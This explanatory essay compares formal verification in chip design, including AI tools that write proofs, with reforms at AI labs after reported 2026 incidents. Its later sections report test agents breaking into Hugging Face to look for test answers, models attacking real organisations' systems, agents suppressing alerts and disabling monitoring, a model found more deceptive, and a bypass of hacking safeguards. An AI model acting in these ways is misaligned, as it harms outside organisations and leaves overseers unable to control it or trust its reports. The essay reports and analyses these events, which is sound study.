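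The recall may have done a little more for property checking, by making managers more willing to pay for methods that go beyond simulation. But AT&T was already using model checking on a commercial chip in the late 1980s, and Intel started building its own model checkers in 1990, four years before the recall. In the 2007 survey, 13 years after the recall, at most about a fifth of projects reported using formal verification. If the recall had strongly influenced the whole industry, adoption should have been higher by then. Most of these projects weren't designing processors with complicated dividers, so Intel's experience was less relevant to them.

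Full proofs of floating-point arithmetic are the change at other chip makers most likely to have resulted from the recall. They address the kind of error that caused it, AMD began its first one within months, and Arm's engineer still cited the loss about two decades later. The recall explains companies' interest in these proofs better than it explains the timing of their adoption, since Arm had known about the Pentium error for twenty years before it started using SLEC.

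## What limited adoption

Intel had more reason to use proof than any other chip maker, and more experience with it, yet it checked most of each processor by simulation. Kaivola and colleagues replaced most testing of the Core i7's execution cluster with proof, and also analysed why projects so rarely do this. They argued that the value of a proof depends heavily on how much testing the project does anyway.

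### Four ways to use proof

A team can prove an algorithm correct before anyone has written RTL for it. At that stage there is nothing to simulate, so the only alternative to proof is for engineers to review each other's work. Kaivola and colleagues call Intel's early attempts at this kind of proof "very encouraging". But engineers can still introduce errors when they turn the algorithm into RTL, so the project also needs its later checks.

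Intel usually added formal proof to a full programme of testing. Diligent testing finds most bugs first and gets most of the credit. The remaining bugs lie in extreme corner cases, which a proof reaches only if it covers the design thoroughly. A small proof effort therefore finds nothing new, and a large one finds a handful of bugs at great expense. On the Pentium 4, formal verification found a little over 1% of the logic bugs, and the team thought other checks would have caught most of those. Managers saw a poor return, so projects routinely paid for proof only where an escaped bug would be very visible and very costly. After 1994, Intel accepted that arithmetic was one of those areas.

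Using both proof and testing on the same block of a design saves little testing. Coverage-driven testing relies on tests of listed situations to produce unlisted ones too. Suppose a team lists 100 situations and proves that the design handles 40 of them correctly. If it drops the tests for those 40, it also loses any unlisted situations those tests would have produced. To maintain the same confidence in the rest of the block, the team has to keep testing all 100. Kaivola and colleagues conclude that it is hard for a project to move gradually from testing to proof.

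The remaining choice is to replace testing with proof, as they did, and they give four conditions for this to work. The proofs must apply to pieces of the design as large as those testers simulate, and must cover everything simulation would have covered. The proofs must also connect with the models and checks the rest of the project uses, and give designers timely feedback while the design is changing.

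The execution cluster came close to meeting all four conditions. Symbolic simulation could handle a whole cluster, which is the smallest part of an Intel processor with clean, well-documented interfaces. The team could also reuse code from earlier projects. The bugs that escaped were in places where the team had fallen short of its own conditions, because proofs were late or specifications were wrong.

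Kaivola and colleagues found that proof takes about as much effort as thorough coverage-driven testing when engineers can concentrate on verifying a design instead of inventing methods. The choice then depends on how much risk a company will accept. Proof can cover every case, but a project that relies on it faces more unknowns than one that uses conventional testing.

### When a proof pays for itself

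A proof pays only if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents. If the proof costs *K* and the loss would be *L*, the probability *p* of that loss without the proof must exceed *K*/*L*.

The Core i7 work took about twenty person-years. Intel has not published what that cost, so the calculation needs an assumed salary. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Hardware Engineers* gives a median of $162,460 a year in semiconductor manufacturing in May 2024. An engineer costs more than a salary, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) puts wages at 70% of what private employers spend on staff. Assuming that this average holds for chip engineers, one person-year costs about $232,000, and

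*K* = 20 × $162,460 / 0.70 ≈ $4.64 million.

If a failure costs $475 million, the charge Intel took to replace and write off Pentiums, the break-even probability is 4.64/475, or about 1%. The table shows the results under different assumptions.

| Case | Cost of proof | Loss prevented | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof added to full testing | $4.64 million | $475 million | 1 in 100 |
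| Proof replaces testing that would have taken 18 person-years (assumed) | $0.46 million | $475 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Proof added to full testing, with Intel's 2003 estimate for a similar bug | $4.64 million | $12 billion | 1 in 2,600 |
| Proof added to full testing, for a fault that an update repairs for $1 million (assumed) | $4.64 million | $1 million | None; the proof can't pay |

These figures exclude computers and software licences, which would add to the cost of proof. They also compare recent salaries with a loss in 1994 dollars, which makes proof look less worthwhile than it would after adjusting for inflation. They depend on the proof removing the whole risk, although the Core i7 proofs missed some bugs. They also depend on the company caring only about average cost, and a company that a single recall could ruin would pay more for proof.

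A probability of 1 in 100 is harder to exceed than it may sound, because *p* counts only bugs that get past every other check. If one design in ten contained a disastrous bug and testing missed a tenth of those bugs, *p* would be 1%. Better testing lowers *p*, which makes proof harder to justify as an extra layer. Disasters of this size are also too rare to measure *p*, so managers have to weigh the certain expense of proof against a guess about the risk.

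The proof would pay for itself only if it prevented at least five faults that an update can repair, each otherwise certain to happen. One set of proofs can prevent many faults, so this is possible in a block with many bugs, but testing would find most of those bugs too.

### Specifications that are missing or wrong

Even a company willing to pay for a proof must first say exactly what the design should do, which is much harder outside arithmetic. Wrong specifications accounted for most of the bugs that the Core i7 proofs missed.

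The RTL often depends on facts that nobody has written down. Kaivola and colleagues explain that designers optimise their code using what they know about how the rest of the chip behaves, often until the code is "almost wrong". Such code works only because certain inputs never arrive, and whoever writes the proof has to find out which. In one unit of the Core i7, the circuits that exchange data with memory were so interconnected with the shortcuts between microinstructions that the team struggled to decide where one proof should stop and the next begin.

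Other companies have the same trouble. In the 2022 industry survey, design errors were the leading cause of functional flaws, and Siemens adds that engineers and project managers often complain of changing, incorrect and incomplete specifications. Bad specifications mislead testers too, but a tester can learn from an incomplete one, for example by running a program on the model and seeing whether it crashes, while a proof can't start until someone has stated a property.

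### Designs too large for the tools

Automatic tools often produce only a bounded proof, which shows that no violation can occur within, say, 50 clock ticks of a reset. The design may still fail on the 51st. *From Bounded to Unbounded RTL Proofs via Agentic Construction of Helper Assertions* (Ding, Bai and colleagues, 2026) says that turning a bounded proof into a full one can take experienced engineers months.

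Tests by Ding and colleagues, at the chip maker NVIDIA and the University of California, Los Angeles, show how far present tools fall short. They collected 587 hard properties from 13 families of designs. One of the winners of the 2025 hardware model-checking competition proved, on average, 10.8% of the properties in each family. On ten tasks from production chips, a leading commercial tool working alone found no full proof in 12 hours, and the researchers saw no progress even after 30 hours. A longer run on a bigger computer is therefore unlikely to be enough, and someone has to find the missing facts that make the proof possible.

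### Changing designs, scarce skills and late proofs

A proof applies only to the version of the design that was analysed, so the Core i7 team reran some of its proofs every night and all of them every week. Rerunning a proof takes little effort if it still works. If a design change has broken one of the proof's invariants, someone has to work out whether the design or the proof is at fault.

Few people can do formal verification well. For Kaivola and colleagues, the two hardest tasks were finding invariants and understanding why decision diagrams grew too large in a particular calculation. Both require knowledge of the design as well as the proof tools. The shortage extends beyond proof specialists. Siemens' *Redefining Static and Formal Verification* cites a 2022 forecast that North American demand for chip designers would grow by 50% by 2030, while the rate at which they graduate would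 rise by only 1%. The forecast covers all chip designers and came from a consultancy and the industry's trade association, so it is only a rough guide to the shortage of proof specialists.

According to Kaivola and colleagues, a common complaint on chip projects is that "FV [formal verification] is usually late". Sometimes the verifiers must first solve a research problem, which nobody can schedule. In other cases they start behind the testers, who can reuse material from earlier chips while the verifiers have none. The Intel team responded by collecting "recipes", methods already tried on particular kinds of circuit. The team can estimate how long a proof will take if a recipe fits, and can at least warn the project that it doesn't know if none does.

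Proofs done late in a project are worth less, because testing has already found the easy bugs and repairs have become more expensive. Schedules are still tight. Siemens EDA reports that in 2026 verification takes roughly half of project time and most projects are behind schedule.

### How Intel's graphics group spread the method

Some obstacles had more to do with how companies organise their work. In *Making Formal Property Verification Mainstream* (2017), KiranKumar, Seligman and colleagues described an attempt to overcome these on Intel's graphics chips. They had expected formal verification to be widely used at the company, but found experts working in small areas and covering only a small part of what the tools could handle.

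The group gave three reasons for the limited adoption of formal verification. Designers were afraid of it, and the group's presentation by KiranKumar and colleagues lists the belief that it is "only meant for PhDs" among the myths. Managers were used to weekly reports on how many tests had passed, but they couldn't see similar progress on a proof until it was complete. The specialists also struggled to show what the company got for its money.

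To make the method less daunting, the group built a graphical program that set up the tools automatically. The group also wrote ready-made properties for common components such as arbiters. Every cluster got a local expert, and about 85 engineers took two weeks of training, followed by four weeks of on-site help.

The group divided each proof into stages so that a manager could see each week how much of the plan was complete. On an arbiter shared by four units, engineers first allowed only two units to make requests, then three, then all four, and finally switched on the circuits used for testing the chip. They added more demanding properties along the way. Each designer became responsible for the formal checks on their own unit, and the project could not pass its milestones without those checks. Scripts regularly reran finished proofs as the RTL changed.

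Testing had already passed a major milestone when the drive began, and the simulations were stable. Engineers still found about 15 bugs in the first two weeks and more than 80 within 12 weeks. One was in an arbiter with three requesters and two output ports. Requester 1 could use only the first port, requester 3 only the second, and requester 2 either. If all three kept requesting access while the ports became free in turn, the arbiter gave the first port to requester 2 every time, and requester 1 never got access.

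Another bug appeared only when a 32-bit counter held the hexadecimal value 80010000 and the inputs A, B, B, B then arrived in that order. The circuit should have subtracted 2 to give 8000FFFE, but it gave 8001FFFE, as if the borrow had never reached the upper half of the number. To find the bug, a random test would have to hit that one counter value out of more than four billion, together with the right inputs.

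KiranKumar and colleagues calculated that formal verification had given 220 times the return of simulation. For each method, they divided the number of bugs found by the cost in engineers' time and computer time. They then weighted the results by how long simulation would probably have taken to find the same bugs. They admit that sceptics might call them biased. A bug that random simulation would take years to find can make the ratio almost arbitrarily high, so the figure mostly reflects how rare the bugs were and is a poor measure of how much money Intel saved. One engineer's comment in their presentation is easier to interpret. Testers had estimated that checking a set of changes to one unit would take six to eight weeks, and formal verification took less than two.

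These results don't fit the Core i7 team's warning that adding a little proof to thorough testing finds nothing new. This is partly because the graphics group mostly hunted for bugs in blocks that suited the tools, and accepted bounded proofs where it couldn't complete full ones. The Core i7 team had itself named bounded searches as an exception that worked well. The drive shows that ordinary designers can learn to do this within weeks, but not that they could have replaced testing. A central team still had to take over when a proof became too hard.

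### AI tools that write properties and proofs

Since about 2024, researchers have tried to automate the two tasks that most needed specialists, stating properties and finding the facts needed to complete a proof. Engineers write properties as assertions, lines of code that state what must always be true of a design. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) compares 19 systems that use large language models to write assertions.

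*From Language to Logic (2026)* lists the typical mistakes of a model given only the RTL and a specification: wrong signal names, wrong assumptions about clocks and resets, and sequences that don't match the circuit's timing. The usual remedy is to run a proof tool on each assertion and return any error to the model so it can try again. The system in *Knowledge Graphs, the Missing Link in Agentic AI-based Formal Verification (2026)* also sorts failures by cause, so that an agent corrects a bad assertion but reports a real bug to the designers. Its assertions covered 95.8% of the reachable code in the best case and 33.8% in the worst. Saarthi, the system in *Agentic AI-based Coverage Closure for Formal Verification (2026)*, passes a task to human experts if its agents can't resolve it after a set number of attempts.

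Proof tools can't catch every bad assertion. Suppose a specification requires a reply within three clock ticks, and the RTL sometimes takes four. A model that reads the RTL may write "a reply arrives within four ticks". The tool will prove this, and the bug will remain. Zheng and colleagues warn that assertions derived from RTL can reproduce its errors, while those derived from the specification alone are more independent but harder to connect to real signals and timing. Some systems insert deliberate faults into the design to see whether the assertions detect them. This is a better test than counting successful proofs, but it depends on how well the inserted faults resemble real ones.

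#### Finding the missing facts

AI has made more progress where people have already written the property. Ding and colleagues built AFRA, a system in which an AI agent writes "helper assertions", additional facts that a proof tool needs to complete a proof. Their example is a circuit that stores three bits, *x*, *y* and *z*, and must never have *x* and *y* both equal to 1. The circuit never breaks this rule, but a proof by induction starts from any state that obeys the rule, including 010, which the circuit can never reach. One clock tick from 010 can set both *x* and *y* to 1, so the proof fails. A helper assertion that excludes 010 lets the proof succeed, provided the tool can also prove that assertion.

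Large designs may need hundreds of helpers that depend on one another, and one missing helper can make dozens of others fail. AFRA therefore looks for loops of unreachable states, such as 010 leading to 011 and back. Assuming the rule for several ticks before checking it excludes short chains of unreachable states, but a loop can continue for any number of ticks, so only another helper can exclude it. Each loop thus shows the agent that a helper is missing. The agent may also add bookkeeping code, such as a count of the packets at each stage of a network chip, as long as this code doesn't affect the design.

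AFRA proved 80.5% of the 587 properties on average across the design families, compared with 36.4% for the same AI model in an ordinary coding tool. On production designs, adding the bookkeeping code raised the share proved from 14.0% to 36.7%, and adding the search for loops raised it to 74.2%. The proof for one unit of a processor's interconnect needed 994 helpers. The invariant for the Core i7's execution cluster had about 800 parts, which people had to find. The designs differ too much for a close comparison, but AFRA automates the kind of work that made Intel's specialists scarce.

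A wrong helper can waste time but can't produce a false proof, because the tool checks every helper independently. Once the helpers existed, the tool could check production properties in a median of 7.3 minutes, so engineers can rerun the proofs after each change. AFRA still failed on many properties in some designs, and people had written or reviewed all the properties it tried to prove. Ding and colleagues don't claim that AFRA can decide when a chip is ready to manufacture.

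#### A divider proved in eleven hours

*QiMeng-TheoremV* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) went further, using AI agents and the theorem prover Lean to prove entire circuits equivalent to reference programs. One circuit was a base-4 SRT divider, the same general kind as the Pentium's. The agents took 10 hours and 46 minutes and produced about 35,000 lines of proof. A commercial equivalence checker had failed to finish after 24 hours.

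The agents divided the problem by inventing simpler models between the circuit and the reference program. Like the Pentium, the circuit keeps its remainder as separate sums and carries, and it produces two digits per clock tick. The first model replaces these with a single whole-number remainder and a quotient *q*, which becomes

16*q* + 4*d₁* + *d₂*

after the digits *d₁* and *d₂*. The second model simply defines the exact quotient, rounded by the IEEE rules. The agents proved that the circuit matches the first model, that the first model matches the second, and that the reference program also matches the second. The circuit and the program must therefore agree.

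The agents' models can be wrong, so the system tests them on random inputs before trying to prove anything. For fused multiply-add, a million tests exposed four mistakes in the agents' first version of the IEEE rules. The full proof took just under 30 hours.

Intel's proof of the Pentium 4 divider took about two and a half person-years, while the agents finished theirs in hours. The agents did have an easier task, because they proved one operation on 32-bit numbers, while Intel's divider performed some twenty variants of three operations. They could also draw on two decades of published methods.

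The agents also verified PicoRV32, a small processor core, against the official specification of RISC-V, an open instruction set. They found a real bug in how PicoRV32 handles FENCE, an instruction that controls the order of memory accesses. RISC-V requires a processor to ignore certain reserved fields in a FENCE instruction. If a program stored 5 in a register and then ran a FENCE that named that register in one of these fields, PicoRV32 changed the 5 to 0.

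The system can't yet handle circuits whose clocks switch on and off to save power. That excludes designs like the Core i7's execution cluster, where such clocks were the main reason the invariant was long.

#### What chip companies use AI for

Practice lags behind the research. Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that 82.8% of 604 participants in the 2026 industry survey said they used AI in verification beyond trials and pilot projects, but only 9.0% described it as broadly integrated across the whole verification flow. The first figure is generous, because the survey counted older machine-learning and optimisation methods as AI. The leading uses were debugging, writing tests and analysing coverage, so most of this AI may be reducing the effort needed for simulation but not for proof.

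The main obstacles participants named were connecting AI to their existing tools, getting good data, and trusting or explaining its results. Cost was not among them. An AI-written proof is easier to trust than an AI's opinion about why a test failed, because a small, well-understood program can check the proof line by line and nothing comparable can check the opinion.

### What cheaper proofs would leave in place

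If AI performs as well on live projects as in these experiments, it will relieve the shortage of people who can find invariants and write proofs. It will also make it possible to verify many circuits that automatic tools can't handle alone. Proofs that take hours to build and minutes to check can keep up with a changing design, so they would no longer have to arrive late.

Lower costs also change when a proof is worth buying. Suppose AI cut the cost of the Core i7 proofs to a tenth, about $464,000. Adding a proof to full testing would then pay if it removed a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $475 million loss. For the fault that an update repairs for $1 million, the proof would still have to remove a more than 46% chance of failure. Cheaper proofs would therefore matter most where failures are expensive, and companies that can patch their products would still have little financial reason to use them.

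Making it easier to prove separate properties also doesn't solve the problem of mixing proof with testing. To stop testing a block, a team needs a specification of everything the block should do, including what the team may assume about neighbouring blocks. AI can draft one, but the draft may repeat the mistakes in the RTL, and only people can decide whether it describes the chip they want. Cao and colleagues could find the FENCE bug because RISC-V has an official machine-readable specification. In their test, the specification was 56,482 lines long, while the processor core was 1,240 lines. Most blocks inside a commercial chip have no comparable specification.

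## What AI companies changed after incidents in 2025 and 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, without being told to. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and is one of the AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Hugging Face runs a platform where people share models and datasets. Although its known cost is far smaller, the intrusion is probably the AI labs' closest counterpart to Intel's division error, because it led both OpenAI and a competitor to change how they check their models.

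### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out long tasks with little human direction. The company did not yet know whose model they used. The agents had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but staff found no sign that they had tampered with public models or datasets. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and informed law enforcement. It later said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

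On 20 July, OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests, and it made this public the next day. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that it had been measuring how well several models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off to show the most they could do. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a more capable prototype. The models broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers.

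In a longer account published on 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI blames the intrusion partly on agents that rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents already had an answer that OpenAI's grading program would accept, so the break-in did not improve their scores, but many kept going because they expected a stricter check.

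OpenAI also missed a warning. One of its teams had seen some of the agents' unauthorised behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was. OpenAI published within a day of connecting the attack to its tests, whereas Intel had kept its division error quiet for months. OpenAI's disclosure of other incidents is disputed. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing on more than 80 occasions, and that it had made only 27 of them public.

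### What the incident cost

OpenAI used 3 million hours of computing time on GPUs, the chips that run AI models, to investigate. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, asked three specialists to estimate the cost. Their estimates ranged from $4 million to $15 million, depending on the chips, with about $7 million most likely. The highest estimate is about 3% of Intel's $475 million charge. OpenAI may have taken the computing time from its existing research budget instead of paying extra for it. Delays to research may have cost more, but OpenAI has described that cost only as "great".

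OpenAI's costs were small partly because the prototype that did most of the damage had never gone on sale. The company had nothing to recall and could deactivate the prototype, encrypt it and restrict researchers' access to it.

Hugging Face also had to clean up its own systems, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing and a full record of what the agents did. OpenAI had agreed to neither request when The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* that month. A group of 15 states demanded more information from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. An AI safety group sued OpenAI, ABC News reported on 30 September in *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

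California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's "unsafe experiments" (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). It wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make the company surrender any profits from the practices the state objects to. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the state had singled out the company over a problem that every major lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

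California is also asking for $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. If a court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation by both, the penalties would come to

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

To match Intel's 1994 charge, it would have to find 95,000 violations by both. That is conceivable if it counts every customer OpenAI misled, so the final cost could still be large.

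An episode in June looked more like a product recall. Kahn and Forlini (2026) recount in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that the US government put export controls on two models from Anthropic, the lab that makes Claude, after Amazon found a way around one model's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic had to switch both models off for everyone, including its own employees. It strengthened the safeguards and agreed to help develop a common scale for grading such failures, and the government lifted the controls after two weeks. Unlike Intel in 1994, Anthropic could repair its product centrally, as a chip maker can when a microcode update is enough to fix a flaw.

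### Changes that the incident caused

OpenAI's clearest responses each address something that went wrong in July.

| Area | During the incident | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | OpenAI did not run its monitors of models' written reasoning on these tests | It requires them whenever it trains or tests a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools |
| Isolation | The barriers between the tests and the internet failed | It is building stronger barriers and attacks them in simulation to find weaknesses |
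| Alarms | A warning from May did not lead to an adequate response | Staff should stop an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false |
| Training | Agents kept working on tasks they could not solve | Models earn rewards for reporting a broken task or stopping safely |

The "training" in the first row is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and a program rewards its successes.

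OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the activity being monitored. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That calculation is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had already improved the monitors using what it learned from the attack, and the next failure may look different.

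Even a prompt alert leaves time for damage. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious, and staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events in an intrusion that, according to California, lasted about two and a half days. At that average rate, agents could cause more than 280 further events during the hour allowed for alerting and review. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe alerts to shut agents down automatically.

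OpenAI's best-known response was a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, but the incident was only one reason for it. OpenAI also had evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Astra had played no part in the attack. According to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the policy already committed OpenAI to pause development at that level, so OpenAI might have stopped some of this work without the incident.

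OpenAI also gave differing reasons for the wider safeguards. On 18 August it told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Eight days later it wrote that it was strengthening them in response to the incident and, separately, to Astra's abilities. The second account fits the details better, because the rules for stopping safely and passing on warnings address specific faults that occurred in July, while OpenAI introduced its strictest controls because of Astra.

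#### Anthropic and Meta check their own tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that the company began reviewing its own hacking tests because of OpenAI's disclosure. The review started on 23 July, two days after that disclosure. The same day, Anthropic found signs that Claude might have reached the internet and halted all such tests.

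Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had entered the real systems of other organisations. The six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

These cases differed from OpenAI's. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside firm that ran the test environment, had left the connection open. The oldest of the three models involved kept attacking after writing in its reasoning that a target was real, while the newest stopped once it concluded this. Anthropic thinks newer models may behave better, but warns that three cases are too few to establish this.

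Anthropic promised more continuous monitoring of tests and stricter checks on outside suppliers, and began talks with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, about an independent review. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an automatically generated summary, adds that the company temporarily halted training and reorganised some of its work.

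Meta announced on 6 August that one of its models had also hacked another company during a test. An Associated Press report carried by SHOOTonline attributes the hack to a configuration error at Irregular, the same firm that ran Anthropic's tests. Both labs had relied on Irregular's setup without checking it well enough.

Anthropic's review resembles AMD's 1995 decision to have the K5's division program proved correct. Each company responded to a competitor's public failure by looking for the same kind of fault in its own work, but only Anthropic found any.

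### Changes that came later

Several larger changes followed between July and December. The incident contributed to some of them, but most also had earlier causes.

On 28 July, employees of the leading labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI progress. The letter did not ask any company to slow down yet. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) reports that 1,224 people signed it and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the intrusion appeared to have alarmed people inside the labs. But the signers' main concern was AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control them, and Anthropic had published a similar warning in June. Many of the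 signers already had this concern, though the intrusion may have made it more urgent and led more people to sign.

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI had tightened its alignment requirements in August, partly because of the intrusion, so the intrusion probably made this decision more likely. But a model with these faults might have failed the older requirements too. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

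Both companies then let outside evaluators work inside them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

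The incident probably contributed to this. OpenAI had invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate the behaviour of its models in July, and Anthropic had approached METR about its own cases. Still, the labs had used outside testers for years. The new arrangements mainly gave those testers better access and more freedom to report what they found.

The US government's role is harder to trace to the events of July. On 29 September, companies signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, from Reuters in December, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Both deadlines were still ahead in early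 December, so these were promises and not yet changes in practice.

The US government had started to act well before the intrusion. Kahn and Forlini date the shift to April, when the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed security officials and financial regulators. In early June, President Trump invited labs to let the government test their models for 30 days before release, and the export controls on Anthropic followed that week. By mid-July, the White House was reviewing a proposal for an industry body to set standards. Concern about Mythos's abilities may have contributed as much to the accord as the actions of OpenAI's models did.

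### A bigger bill that changed less

If cost alone drove reform, Anthropic's earlier settlement with book authors should have changed more than the intrusion did. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and a court gave final approval in July 2026. The settlement is more than three times Intel's $475 million charge in 1994, and still larger than that charge adjusted for inflation, which is roughly $1 billion.

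The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, but the company had already changed how it obtained books. It began buying printed books in bulk and scanning them in 2024, according to Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling in the same case. Anthropic could continue training models on books without authors' permission, because Alsup held that this was fair use and objected only to the pirated library.

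The payment did not end the dispute, because some publishers opted out and sued separately. One of them, the publisher of "Chicken Soup for the Soul", sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several other companies in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘Chicken Soup’ Publisher Adds to Copyright Suits of AI Giants* (2026). The publisher accuses all of them of training on pirated copies.

The settlement had little effect on how labs check their models because no check had failed. Anthropic's staff chose to download the books, and the model did nothing unexpected with them. To prevent a repeat, a company needs a purchasing policy and good records of where its data comes from. The intrusion cost much less, as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, but it exposed faults in testing, and the labs changed how they test. What a failure reveals seems to matter more here than its cost, as it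 did with Intel's Cougar Point recall.

### Does a warning shot bring reform?

People who worry about AI have long debated whether a "warning shot", a limited disaster that alerts people to a greater danger, would make companies and governments act. OpenAI called its own incident a warning shot. Some security experts had told Fortune that it would take a "Three Mile Island for AI", a reference to the 1979 nuclear accident, to prompt action.

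The argument for reform is that a real event is harder to dismiss than a forecast. Peter Wallich, who used to work at the British government's AI Security Institute, said people had often treated the idea of AI acting against its users' wishes as "science fiction". After July there was a named victim and a published timeline to point to. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge doubted that one incident would bring regulation by itself, but thought that several in a short time could.

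Some earlier disasters led to safety reforms. In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans, and the following year Congress required drug makers to show that new medicines were safe before selling them. Within a year of the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear companies had set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Reformers had been pressing for a new drug law since 1933, and Intel had been funding verification research for several years when its divider failed. In both cases the disaster gave people a reason to adopt a remedy that was already under development.

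Sceptics can point out that people who take the same attack seriously can still favour opposite remedies. After the attack, commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse it because the requests looked like hacking, so the company used an open Chinese model instead. Delangue concluded that defenders need open models without these restrictions. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that dozens of companies led by Nvidia formed an alliance to build open defensive tools, and that many of them had just urged the government not to ban open models. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford, however, expected governments to restrict open models.

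Companies can also abandon voluntary changes. Axios reported that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that several people who had led safety work at OpenAI had recently left, and that market pressure would affect how long the new caution lasted. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was more hopeful and thought the pause could guide how labs handle later safety concerns.

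A precedent from computer security fits the sceptics' case quite well. In November 1988 a student's self-copying program, the Morris worm, spread further than he intended and disrupted thousands of computers. Within weeks, the US Defense Department's research agency funded a team to coordinate responses to such emergencies. But one kind of programming error the worm exploited remained common for decades. The chip industry's later failures also led to many repairs but few changes in how companies checked designs.

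The incident OpenAI disclosed in 2026 quickly led to reform inside AI companies. Within six weeks of the disclosure, two competing labs had found failures of their own, and OpenAI had published new rules for monitoring and for stopping tests. But by early December the incident had not led to a binding federal requirement for safeguards during internal testing, the stage at which all these failures happened. The lawsuits could still impose such safeguards on OpenAI, and the standards due in January may show whether the voluntary commitments have much substance.

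### More testing and monitoring, but no proof

The main changes at OpenAI and Anthropic were to extend monitoring, strengthen isolation, retrain models and invite outsiders to inspect their work. None of these relied on formal verification. They can make a failure less likely or easier to catch, but none of them shows that it can't happen. For instance, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise systems during this test can fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. But OpenAI measured that drop on a sample of runs, much as simulation tests a chip on a sample of inputs.

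Monitoring has a further weakness because an AI agent may interfere with it, whereas a faulty divider in a chip gives the same wrong answer whether or not it is being tested. Boone reports that California's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, OpenAI published research that found more capable models are harder to supervise.

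One of OpenAI's new controls does resemble a specification. The company says it designed its networks so that breaching any single part isn't enough to give unauthorised access to the internet or to other internal networks. Engineers could in principle write this as a formal property and use a model checker to test it on a simplified model of the network. OpenAI instead describes having its own AI models repeatedly attack the barriers to look for gaps.

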